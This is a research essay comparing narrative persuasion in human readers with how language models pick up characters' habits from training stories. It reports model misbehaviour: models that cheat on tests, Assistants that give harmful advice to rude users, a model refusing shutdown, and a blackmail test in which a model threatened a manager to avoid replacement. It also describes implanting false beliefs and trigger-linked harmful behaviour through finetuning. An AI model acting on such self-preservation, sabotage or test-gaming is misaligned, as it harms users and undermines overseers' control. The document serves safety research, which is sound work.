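Evidence about behaviour is scarcer than evidence about opinion. Braddock and Dillard's largest effect, r = 0.23, is for behaviour, but it comes from only five studies with 978 people, compared with 40 studies for attitudes. Only seven of the 66 delayed effects that Oschatz and Marker collected concerned actual behaviour. Stories did better on those, but some of the seven may come from the same study.

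Rahmani and colleagues had more evidence and concluded that stories do change behaviour. Their estimate of 0.21 standard deviations supports this, but the lower end of its confidence interval is 0.008, barely above zero. Across all outcomes, the average effect was larger in laboratories (0.32) than in field experiments (0.11), where the interval (−0.08 to 0.30) includes zero. In a laboratory, people have little to do except watch. They may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see, and can easily answer questions to match.

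Intentions are a poor substitute for behaviour for the same reason. A person who intends to be screened for cancer still has to make an appointment and turn up. Intentions changed by about 0.30 standard deviations, somewhat more than behaviour did, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference.

The best-known claim that identification changes behavior comes from research on experience-taking. Shortly before an election, Kaufman and Libby had students read a story about a student who overcomes obstacles in order to vote. They varied whether the story was in the first or third person and whether its hero attended the readers' own university. Those who read a first-person story about a student at their own university did the most experience-taking and were also the most likely to say afterwards that they had voted.

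This goes beyond a stated intention, but it is still self-reported. People tend to overreport voting, and a story about an admirable voter could make them more eager to claim that they had voted too. Official turnout records would show whether they had. The experiment was also small, and the benefit depended on a particular combination of narration and university, so the result especially needs repeating with a larger group.

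Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2018) measured sharing directly in *Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?* An adult read young children a picture book about sharing. One group heard a version with animals that dressed and behaved like people, and another heard a version with humans in their place. A third group heard a book on an unrelated subject. Before and after the reading, the children could give some of their stickers to another child. Those who heard the human version gave away more stickers after the reading than before, while the other two groups gave away fewer.

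Both versions had the same moral, so hearing it wasn't enough. The children may have identified more with characters who looked like them. Or they may have failed to see that a lesson about raccoons applied to their own stickers, which would be a failure to transfer the lesson rather than to identify with a character. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The study measured actual behavior that required children to give something up, but only for one story, in one session, minutes after the reading.

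Field trials can test larger audiences over longer periods. *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera, 2019) randomly assigned young adults in urban Nigeria to screenings of *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people and HIV, or of another drama. Months later, the *Shuga* viewers knew more about HIV and were more likely to have been tested for it. Among women, fewer *Shuga* viewers tested positive for chlamydia. Because that result came from laboratory tests, it can't be explained by viewers giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

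The effects were stronger among viewers who reported being more involved in the narrative, as transportation theory predicts. But involvement wasn't assigned, and viewers who already worried about HIV may have paid closer attention. The series also gave viewers a lot of information about testing and treatment. So although the results are strong evidence that a drama can change behaviour, they only weakly support identification or absorption as the reason.

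Green, Wilke and Cooper (2020) showed short dramas about domestic violence in randomly chosen villages in rural Uganda, in a trial reported in *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (this is the political scientist Donald Green, not Melanie Green). Several months later, villagers were no less likely to condone such violence, but they were more willing to report it to the authorities, and fewer women said that they had experienced it. Willingness is an intention and the figures on violence come from interviews, so neither measure is as objective as a medical test. Still, an experimenter who had measured only attitudes would have concluded that the dramas failed.

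### When a story changes what readers do

In the successful cases, the story showed one particular act, and its audience soon had an opportunity to perform it. The students had an election coming, the children had stickers in front of them, and the viewers in Nigeria could go for an HIV test. None of these experiments varied the opportunity by itself, so the idea that it mattered is an inference from a few successes. But it would help explain the result from Uganda, where the dramas gave people something definite to do about violence without changing what they thought of it.

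A story doesn't seem to need an educational purpose to influence people. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations for educational dramas, which were made to change minds, and 0.24 for dramas made mainly to entertain. The comparison isn't fair, since researchers tended to test the educational dramas in the field and the others in laboratories, where effects are larger.

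A story can apparently influence people without convincing them that everyone else behaves as its characters do. Effects on perceived social norms averaged only 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.30, although just eight studies had measured them. In the Nigerian trial, also telling some viewers what other people thought made no significant difference to the results.

Writers can influence identification most reliably through perspective, because it works when experimenters assign it at random. Resemblance between reader and character is less reliable, and in the voting experiment it seemed to help only together with first-person narration. These findings do not establish an effect on conduct, because the experiments that changed perspective most cleanly measured attitudes, while the trials that measured conduct most convincingly compared whole dramas with each other.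 To test whether perspective affects conduct, an experiment could tell a large sample of readers the same story from one of two perspectives and record what they did some weeks later.

The changes also tend to be narrow. Rahmani and colleagues note that the experiments offer few examples of stories that broadly changed people's values, and that attitudes usually changed only on the issues the story raised. A viewer of *MTV Shuga* may become more willing to take an HIV test, but there is little reason to expect her to become more careful about her health in general.

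## Whether calling a story fiction, or its hero a villain, prevents the effect

Crime novels don't make most readers want to kill anyone, and a common explanation is that readers know the story is invented and the murderer is wicked. Signalling the same things in a training text might keep a language model from adopting a character's behaviour. A publisher can label the text as invented or false, the narrator can disapprove of the character, or the plot can punish the character. For example, the stories about Odile Marsh, the pharmacist who gives bad advice to rude customers, could have the word "fiction" on the cover, a narrator who calls her vindictive, and an ending in which she loses her licence.

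### Readers who know that a story is invented

In their first two experiments with "Murder at the Mall", Green and Brock told some students that the story was a report from an Ohio newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the first experiment, they also printed one version in newspaper columns and the other like a page from a literary magazine. The label generally didn't affect how absorbed the students became or what they believed afterwards.

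In the first experiment, 32 of 95 students misremembered how their text had been labeled or said they didn't know. Among those who remembered correctly, the few differences between the fiction and news groups went in opposite directions. Readers of the "fiction" thought stabbings were more frequent in the first experiment, while readers of the "news" moved further toward the story on two other beliefs in the second. Each group had only about 20 to 30 people, so both results may be due to chance.

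Ignoring a "fiction" label can also be reasonable. Novelists invent people and events but usually leave the rest of the world as it is, so a reader can learn from a novel how a court or a hospital works. Factual errors in a story are a harder test of whether readers ignore the label, because a reader who knows the truth has good reason to reject them.

The psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues ran that test by having people read short stories that contained information about the real world (*Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003). The readers relied on the stories even when these contradicted fairly well-known facts. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) tried to prevent this. Warning students that the stories contained errors made no difference, and neither did simplifying the prose, which should have left them more attention for spotting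 mistakes. Asking readers to check for errors after every sentence helped, but they still repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the study.

The influence of false claims in fiction can also last. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007), 58 people read a story about a kidnapping whose characters make 16 general claims, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Everyone rated statements about the claims on a nine-point scale, either on the same day or two weeks later. Compared with the unrelated story, the false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points on the same day and 0.61 points after two weeks.

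Appel and Richter suggest that readers at first discount a claim because it comes from fiction, and later remember the claim but forget where they read it. They didn't test this explanation, though they cite evidence from Marsh and colleagues that readers become worse at tracing information to a story after about a week. The experiment is better evidence that the effect lasted two weeks than that it grew. The statistically significant result is that the gap between true and false claims widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points, but part of that came from a small rise for the true claims. The change from 0.34 to 0.61 is only about one and a half times its standard error.

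A fiction label may even make readers less critical. Green, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact versus fiction labeling*, had 392 students read a speech described as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Students seemed to read the "real" speech more critically, yet the two versions were equally persuasive. All of these studies measured beliefs, so they can't show whether a label stops readers from behaving like a character.

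### Warnings in a model's training data

Models can also learn from text that they would recognise as false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by finetuning it on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages for each claim. The claims ranged from the plausible, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival league, to the egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

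Three tests checked whether the model believed an implanted claim or merely repeated it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F, should use the higher figure when writing code for a smart oven. It should also maintain the claim through four rounds of argument with another model, and represent it internally much as it represents things it already knows. Most implanted claims passed the first two tests, but the model often abandoned egregious ones when challenged. Results on the third test were mixed. A standard classifier that judges truth from the model's internal activity classed most implanted claims as true. A stricter classifier, tested on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, could distinguish all but the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge. One of the signals it used was related to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some of these claims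 a little like suppositions.

Slocum and colleagues then added warnings and instructions to the training text, and removed them before testing.

| Added to the training text | Plausible false claims | Egregious false claims |
|---|---|---|
| One-line warning that the document is false | Still believed | Belief weakened |
| Warning that also lists what is false | Still believed | Belief weakened |
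| Warning in training chats instead of documents | Still believed | Belief weakened |
| Instruction to pretend, above each document | Belief weakened on one demanding test | Belief blocked |
| Instruction to pretend, as the system prompt of training chats | Belief blocked | Belief blocked |

When the experimenters asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily detected the warning and identified the text as false. So either the models don't use this ability during training, or they do and learn the content anyway. The reputation of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference either. On that point, *Story Imprinting* also cites a 2026 paper by Mayne and colleagues, *Negation neglect: When models fail to learn negations in training*.

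A label can have some effect if earlier training has shown that it is informative. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about famous people, replacing their names with random aliases. Separate lines defined the aliases, each starting with one of two meaningless tags. One tag was used only for definitions that agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and the other only for definitions that didn't. When the team then trained the model on new definitions without any answers, it learned more from those with the reliable tag.

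The differences were small but statistically significant, and they shrank when the tags were less consistent. The model also learned something from the unreliable definitions. On one test, it did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable tag, and the experimenters couldn't explain why. In ordinary training data, the word "fiction" is probably a much weaker signal than these tags, because novels contain a lot of accurate detail. That could explain why a model learns to give less weight to text with an artificial tag but hardly responds to a plain warning.

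### Why an instruction can succeed where a warning fails

In October 2025, two teams published papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues). Both found that a model learns less of an unwanted behaviour from its training data if the training prompts explicitly ask for it. The developer leaves the request out of prompts after training.

Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to do both. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the same examples, the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. Wichers and colleagues trained models on programs that cheated on their tests. When the training prompts included a request to cheat, the models later wrote programs that didn't cheat, and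 they still became better at coding. Irrelevant changes to the prompts had a much smaller effect.

Both teams give roughly the same explanation. Training changes a model to the extent that the model's predictions are wrong. If the prompt already makes it answer in Spanish, a Spanish answer leaves little to correct. Wichers and colleagues also tested a simple mathematical version in their full *Inoculation Prompting* paper. It assumes that the change in ordinary behaviour is a fixed fraction k of the change under the training prompt, so that roughly

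change in ordinary behaviour = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt already produces)

If k is 0.5 and every answer in the data contains bad advice, a model that never gives bad advice under a neutral prompt would give it 50% of the time after training. If an instruction already makes the model give bad advice 90% of the time, the increase would be only 5 points. The formula also predicts that an instruction can make a trait rarer than it was before training, if the instruction produces more of the trait than the data contains. The team saw this happen once. In the same experiment, they trained a model on playful, brief answers while asking for brevity, and it kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

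Other results support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out a behaviour more strongly before training tended to be better at preventing its spread, although the correlation was noisy. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that someone called Alice writes in capitals and someone called Bob in Spanish. They report that prompts relying on such an invented association worked only after the model had learned it.

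A short warning fails on this account because it doesn't lead the model to expect what follows. A model that reads "This document is false" still can't predict that the cakes will go in at 450°F, so it has to learn the number. The longer warning is harder to explain, because it summarised the false claims and so made them predictable. Slocum and colleagues suggest instead that an instruction to pretend gives the model a role, and that training then changes how the model plays that role but not its ordinary truthful character. A warning gives the model no such role, and the text below it still reads like a normal article. The two explanations are compatible, and neither implies that a model will learn less just because it can tell that a text is false.

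*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) offers related evidence from models trained on documents that came with the relevant fact in a system prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from prompting alone, but they resisted argument less well than beliefs from ordinary synthetic document finetuning. The comparison between the two training methods isn't exact, because the system prompt method used 200 to 500 documents per fact and ordinary finetuning used 10,000.

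Each *Story Imprinting* example began with a request for a story, which is a kind of fiction label, but the models still picked up the characters' habits. The inoculation account predicts this, because the request never mentioned the habit, and from the request alone a model would have predicted an ordinary helper. If the account is right, a request for "a story in which a pharmacist gives bad advice to anyone who insults her" should weaken the effect. This would be easy to test by putting new requests before the same 6,000 stories.

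The request would probably have to mention the insult. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a special marker in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model became broadly harmful whenever the marker appeared. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts did little to prevent this. A different prompt worked well. It described the assistant as malicious only when the message contained an unusual token, without identifying the token.

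To use the method, developers have to know in advance which behaviour they want to avoid. Wichers and colleagues found that the method sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful instructions, and that its benefit sometimes shrank with repeated passes through the data. It also doesn't erase the behaviour. Models that Tan and colleagues had protected with it still became broadly harmful under some system prompts, including "You write insecure code".

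### Punished, unreliable and polite villains

A cautionary tale shows bad behaviour and its bad consequences. Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) tested such tales on children aged three to seven in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* They told each child not to peek at a toy, left the child alone with it, then read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked. Children who had peeked were no more likely to admit it after hearing *Pinocchio* or *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which liars suffer, than after hearing an unrelated story. They were more likely to admit it after hearing the tale of the young George Washington, whose father praises him for confessing that he cut down a cherry tree. When the experimenters rewrote that tale's ending to stress the bad consequences of lying, the benefit disappeared.

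The tales in which a liar is punished didn't teach the children honesty, but they didn't teach them to lie either. The cherry-tree story may have worked because, like the voting and sticker stories, it showed an act that its audience could soon perform, in this case owning up.

Punishing the character may not protect a language model, because the model predicts each word only from the words before it. When it trains on the sentence in which Odile gives a customer the wrong dose, the later loss of her licence can't make that sentence easier to predict. The model should therefore learn to link insults with bad advice much as it would if she got away with it. It also learns from the ending that pharmacists who do this lose their licences. The ending may also change how the model represents the deed, and a model that reasons before answering might recall the penalty and hold back.

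Disapproval should work better before the deed than after it. If the narrator calls Odile vindictive in the first paragraph, her bad advice is less surprising. She also seems less like the Assistant, which should weaken her influence if the affinity effect holds. A notorious name might do the same. A model already predicts treachery from Iago, so training on one more betrayal should change it little. These are all predictions, since the narrator in the *Story Imprinting* sabotage stories doesn't comment on anyone's actions. Researchers could test them by moving the same condemning sentence from the end of each story to the beginning.

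The effect of an unreliable narrator is harder to predict. Suppose Odile tells the story herself and insists that she gave every customer excellent advice, while small details show that she didn't. A model may well detect this, since models in the spreadsheet experiment picked up preferences that no character had stated. But Llama treated the contents of false documents as true even though it could identify the documents as false when asked. A model would probably learn Odile's habit, and perhaps also her flattering description of it, but no experiment described here has tested this.

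The polite, competent villain is the best-tested of these cases in models, because the helpers in the sabotage stories are villains of this kind. Both models picked up the helpers' habit, so a character's bad conduct doesn't by itself keep a model from copying it. It is unknown whether explicitly calling the helpers villains would have prevented this. Even if it did, Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the habit could return when a system prompt asked the Assistant to play a similar character.

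## Whether a model identifies with a character

Suppose a model trains on stories about Odile Marsh, and its Assistant later gives bad advice to rude users. Whether it is fair to say that the model identified with her, as a reader might, depends on what the training changed. There are at least three explanations, and they lead to different predictions.

### Three explanations of transfer

After training on text about someone who punishes insults, the model may come to believe that it is an assistant that punishes insults, and act accordingly. Documents that mention a model by name plausibly work like this. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only during evaluations. The model then added them when the prompt stated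 or implied that it was being evaluated. If stories work the same way, stories about AIs should influence the model far more than stories about pharmacists. The model's description of itself should also change along with its behavior, and correcting the belief should correct the behavior.

The Persona Selection Model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in February 2026, treats training as evidence about a character. Pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over the kinds of character the Assistant might be, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each later training example pairs an input x with an output y. It raises the probability of characters who would have answered x with y and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't. Marks and colleagues state this in words, but it is Bayes' rule:

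P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(y₁ | x₁, persona) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, persona)

The first factor on the right is how probable the persona was before the examples, and the others are how well it predicts each one. (The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.)

Their main example is a model that expressed a wish to harm people after Betley and colleagues finetuned it to slip security flaws into code. A programmer who inserts flaws unasked is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. Similarly, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and claimed the United States had 38 states.

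A commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory would have explained the opposite result just as well. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know little about security, so a model that stayed harmless would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data looked egregious or malicious, not like ordinary accidents.

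Suppose the model initially treats malicious programmers as a thousand times less probable than careless ones, but a malicious programmer is 10% more likely to produce each flawed program. After n programs, the odds of malice against carelessness are 1.1ⁿ / 1000, which passes 1 at the 73rd program. Finetuning datasets contain thousands of examples, so the result depends on which character predicts the examples better rather than on how rare malicious programmers are. The two sides disagreed about which character does, since the commenter thought many of the flaws were ordinary sloppiness. The commenter's request for predictions made in advance is therefore reasonable.

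The third explanation, which *Story Imprinting* proposes, is pattern matching between internal states. It requires only that a chat put the model in a state like the one the stories produced. The model doesn't need a belief about itself or a conclusion about who the Assistant is. The experiments put some limits on what can count as similar. The model's state presumably reflects that the stories are fictional and about humans, but the habits also appear in chats that are neither, so those differences can't matter very much. A character's conduct before the trigger does matter a lot.

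This explanation also covers an odd result in *Story Imprinting*. After the trigger, the Assistant sometimes seemed slightly more human, though it still said it was an AI when asked. That would make sense if the chat had recreated part of the state that the stories produced.

### Quirks, human characters and changes of persona

Three findings from the story experiments help to separate the explanations.

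| Finding | Belief about itself | Inference about the persona | Response tied to a similar state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant takes up arbitrary quirks, such as talking about bees | Possible | Surprising, unless training can change what a persona does | Expected |
| Stories about humans are enough | Surprising | Possible | Expected if the states overlap |
| A sarcastic system prompt brings out the sarcastic character's quirk | Surprising | Expected | Expected |

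Of the three explanations, the idea that the model has formed a belief about itself fits the evidence least well. None of the stories are about an AI, and in preliminary experiments stories about AIs didn't have significantly more influence. A model with a single settled belief about itself also shouldn't switch from talking about bees to talking about crows as soon as a prompt asks for sarcasm. It could hold a conditional belief, such as "when I am sarcastic, I talk about crows", but that is hard to tell apart from the other two explanations. A more direct test would be to train a model that sabotages rude users on documents stating that it advises everyone carefully. If a belief causes the sabotage, this training should largely stop the sabotage.

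*Story Imprinting* presents the arbitrary quirks as a difficulty for the Persona Selection Model. No familiar kind of person starts talking about bees when told not to do something, so pretraining supplied no such persona for the training to select. The data format adds to the difficulty. In each example, x is a request for a story and y is the story. The sort of character who answers that way is an obliging author. Marks and colleagues themselves point out that a child who is praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act rather than to bully. By that reasoning, training on the sabotage stories should only have made the model a better author.

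The Persona Selection Model has a possible reply, because it doesn't require every ability to come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues give the example of the special syntax that Claude uses to operate other software. No character in the pretraining data knows it, so in their view post-training teaches the model that the Assistant does. Stories could similarly teach the model something new about helpful people in general, and the Assistant would inherit it as one of them. In symbols,

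P(bees | Assistant) = Σ P(bees | persona) × P(persona | Assistant)

where the sum runs over the kinds of persona the Assistant might be. The stories would change the first factor, what each kind of persona does, and leave the second almost alone.

Suppose that after training, friendly helpers talk about bees in 60% of conversations with the trigger, and dismissive ones talk about crows in 60%. If the Assistant has an 80% chance of being friendly and a 15% chance of being dismissive, it will talk about bees in 48% of those conversations and crows in 9%. Kimi-K2.6's actual rates were close to these, at 50% and 10%. A system prompt that swaps the two chances also swaps the quirks. This explanation also works for human characters, since most of the helpful characters in a model's training data are human.

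The reply works, but it weakens the theory, because selection among existing personas no longer explains the quirk if the stories have changed the personas themselves. The formula also fits too easily, since the 80% and 15% above were invented to match this result and other numbers would match other results. To test the formula, researchers would have to measure those chances independently, before looking at the quirks.

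After this repair, the Persona Selection Model is close to the similarity account, but they still differ on what can make a habit carry over. If the model infers a persona, a detail should matter mainly as evidence about what kind of character is speaking, whereas if it responds to a similar state, any shared detail could matter, including the room, the subject or the capital letters in an insult. The polite persona that wrote in French and used lists doesn't help us choose between the accounts, because those features were also strong evidence of which character was speaking in the stories. A better test would set the stories about both types of helper in the same unusual place, such as a lighthouse, and then mention a lighthouse in the chat. If both helpers' quirks became more common, the similarity account would explain it more naturally.

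So far, the similarity account fits the story experiments best, partly because it requires so few assumptions. The Persona Selection Model is more informative where a trait belongs to a recognisable kind of person, as with malicious code. Both could be right. If the model has an internal representation of a friendly helper, two states may be similar because that representation is active in both.

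### Evidence from inside the model

At every token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to concepts. Researchers can measure how strongly a concept is active by projecting the activations onto its direction. They can also steer the model by adding the direction to the activations, then observe what changes.

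Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. These vectors come entirely from text about characters, so if they influence the Assistant, that is evidence that the model uses some of the same representations for characters and the Assistant.

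They tested this by making the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and to avoid those that activated the "hostile" one (r = −0.74). Adding the hostile vector at the words describing an activity lowered its Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, by 303 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would then win about 15%. One of the 64 activities was formatting data into tables and spreadsheets, so the spreadsheet stories might work through vectors like these, but *Story Imprinting* used those stories on other models and measured only behaviour.

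Another of their findings may help explain why an insulted pharmacist and an insulted chatbot might produce similar states. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors from dialogues in which each speaker had a different emotion. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether the speaker was the user or the Assistant, and they resembled the vectors from stories. The vectors for the other speaker's emotion were almost unrelated to these. Replacing the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results. The model therefore seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, rather than the Assistant from everyone else. Marsh and the Assistant are both the current speaker when they reply to an insult.

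The team also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which is active when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. The helpers in the sabotage stories do this, so that representation would be a good place to look for a shared state.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction with fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end. The team defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

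Lu and colleagues also steered two base models toward the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete "My job is to". Steering made the models more likely to describe supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less likely to describe a religious purpose. This suggests that the Assistant gets much of its character from helpful humans, which would explain why stories about humans can change it. In Llama 3.3 70B, sarcasm was among the five traits least similar to the default Assistant, which is consistent with the small influence of sarcastic characters.

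However, the persona dimensions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects content and wording. Two states can therefore differ substantially even with the same persona, so a full account of similarity would have to specify which parts of the state to compare.

According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found internal directions, called persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt could all shift a model along these directions. The Persona Selection Model predicts this because it treats training and prompting as two ways of supplying evidence about one character. Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls how harmful the model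 becomes after finetuning on bad data. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents.

Marks and colleagues caution that all such evidence may be biased, because representations that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it learns later. If so, researchers will tend to find the reused ones and overestimate how much of the Assistant comes from earlier characters.

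Influence functions, an older method, work backwards from an answer to the training text. They estimate how much the probability of the answer would change if a particular training passage counted for slightly more. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a 52-billion-parameter model that had refused consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed "living and learning". One of the most influential passages was a scene with HAL, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL says he enjoys working with humans while a crew member keeps his hand near a cutoff switch.

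That passage is about an AI and shares the word "enjoy" with the answer, so it is weak evidence about human characters. *Story Imprinting* reports a more informative example, in which one of the most influential documents for the refusal was about a human struggling to survive in the desert. This suggests that the model's answer about shutdown drew partly on a human fear of death. But these estimates are approximate, and one document is not enough to establish this. The document and the refusal may also share only the theme of survival, without the model having treated itself as the person in the desert.

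Together, these studies make it likely that a model uses the same representations for story characters and for the Assistant. They don't show that story training changes the Assistant through those representations. To test this, researchers could track the emotion and persona vectors while a model trains on the sabotage stories, then suppress the ones that change and see whether the sabotage disappears.

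### How models compare with human readers

Identification begins with taking a character's perspective, and models do at least keep track of perspectives. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave a model passages in which two people felt different emotions, a later mention of either person reactivated that person's emotion but not the other person's. The model was tracking several people at once, as an author does, rather than taking one person's side. Researchers who study readers change the perspective from which a story is told and measure the effect on readers' attitudes. An equivalent test for a model would tell Marsh's story once from behind the counter and once from the customer's side, then compare how much bad advice the Assistant gives after training on each version. The sabotage stories don't provide that comparison because their narrator describes nobody's thoughts.

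The evidence about feelings is better, if "feeling" means only a representation and its effects. In one test, an AI that works for a company learns that another system will soon replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector instead reduced it to zero. A representation taken from stories about desperate characters can therefore make the Assistant act desperately. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience.

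It also differs from sharing someone's feelings. The team wrote messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, such as excitement about a reckless investment. The emotions active at the end of the user's message were barely related to those active just before the Assistant's reply (r = 0.11), and the "loving" vector rose in every case. The model was preparing a response to the user's feelings rather than taking them on. The nearest counterpart to sharing a character's goals is the preference about spreadsheets, which did pass from characters to the Assistant. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains, and inferences from brains to models need the same caution.

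Some readers reportedly lose track of themselves when they simulate a character deeply, and models can do something that looks similar. Lu and colleagues prompted Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist. When they asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model from Alibaba. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Models stayed within the Assistant's usual range when they gave ordinary help with writing, but requests to write in a particular voice could push them away from it.

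A model doesn't seem to need to lose its identity as the Assistant for a character's habits to transfer, though. In the story experiments, the Assistant generally continued to identify as an AI while it sabotaged the user. In the theory of experience-taking, by contrast, a character influences readers because they lose awareness of themselves, which is why reading in front of a mirror reduced the effect. Researchers could try something similar with a model by adding a reminder that it is an AI assistant to every story request during training. If the habits transferred just as strongly, the resemblance to experience-taking would be superficial.

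None of these studies measured a counterpart to absorption. Transformers have a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, but it has little in common with a reader's attention beyond the name. It operates the same way on a tax form as on a thriller. A model's loss is also a poor measure of absorption. Surprising text causes larger adjustments during training, but so does a random string of digits, which would not absorb a reader.

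Models seem most like readers in how they respond to resemblance, and they show its effect more consistently than people do. But the resemblance comes at a different time. Readers are supposed to identify with a similar character while reading, and to be influenced as a result. The models learned the quirks of both characters during training, and the experimenters chose the sarcastic persona only afterwards, with a system prompt. A comparable reader would read a novel at twenty, become sarcastic at thirty, and only then take up the habits of its most sarcastic character. Research on identification gives no reason to expect this in people. In models, resemblance seems to affect which learned habit appears, and it may also affect learning.

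Researchers have directly measured how the number of training stories affects a model's behavior. In Kimi-K2.6, twenty times as many sabotage stories produced about three times as much harmful advice to rude users. Experiments on human readers usually use a single story. A person who read 2,000 stories about vindictive pharmacists might change too, but it would be hard to find volunteers for that experiment.

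A model's habits persist after training because its parameters stay fixed. They don't fade over the following weeks as a reader's new attitude might, although further training can weaken them. The model's activations, however, change from token to token. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation of a character's emotion that stayed active throughout a text and didn't find a convincing one. The model seems to retrieve the emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant. Lu and colleagues similarly found that the content of the latest user message predicted much of the Assistant's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but very little of how far it had moved since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). They concluded that the position depends mainly on the latest message. If a sabotaging Assistant gives bad advice until the end of a conversation, it may be because the insult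 and its own earlier replies are still in its context.

The main reason not to call the effect identification is that identification is a temporary state that ends with the story, whereas the Assistant's new habit is in the parameters and appears in conversations without a story. In human terms, the effect is closer to imitation. A model might also enter a temporary state like identification while it processes a story. Researchers could use the emotion vectors to look for such a state, but they would still have to show that it causes the lasting change.

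### A story without its plot

A hypothetical experiment could compare two versions of a story. In the 3,000-word version, Marsh is struggling to keep her pharmacy open during a flood when a customer insults her. She calmly recommends a dangerous dose, and the whole town eventually finds out. The 150-word version keeps only the insult and her reply. One group of readers would get the long version and another the short one. One copy of a model would train on a thousand long stories of this kind, and another copy would train on the same stories after similar cuts.

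Transportation theory predicts that the short version will affect readers less, because it gives them little to picture or care about. Green and Brock's experiment with the clown is consistent with this, since readers were less absorbed in the version of the story without the murder.

For models, one could propose a density hypothesis, that a habit transfers more strongly the larger its share of the training text. Marsh's misconduct takes up 5% of the long stories and all of the short ones. If training averages the loss over all tokens, most of each adjustment the long stories make to the model goes toward predicting the flood and the town. Under this hypothesis, the short stories should change the Assistant more, which is the opposite of the prediction for readers.

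The prediction could be wrong, because both models train on the same thousand insults and the same thousand harmful replies. If learning about floods doesn't interfere with learning about insults, the long stories might have about the same effect as the short ones. The density hypothesis is more plausible when both models train on the same total amount of text, because the short stories then contain twenty times as many instances of misconduct.

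Under most of the other explanations, cutting the plot should increase Marsh's influence on the model. A bare exchange between two people is more like a chat, so it should produce an internal state closer to the one a chat produces. It may also be better evidence about Marsh's character. Someone who lashes out after three days without sleep in a flooded shop may be acting from exhaustion, but the short version offers no such excuse. However, cutting too much could weaken her influence. If the long version begins with Marsh patiently helping several customers, those scenes make her resemble the Assistant. The most effective text might then be a few pages of routine good advice followed by an insult and some bad advice, which is roughly what *Story Imprinting* used.

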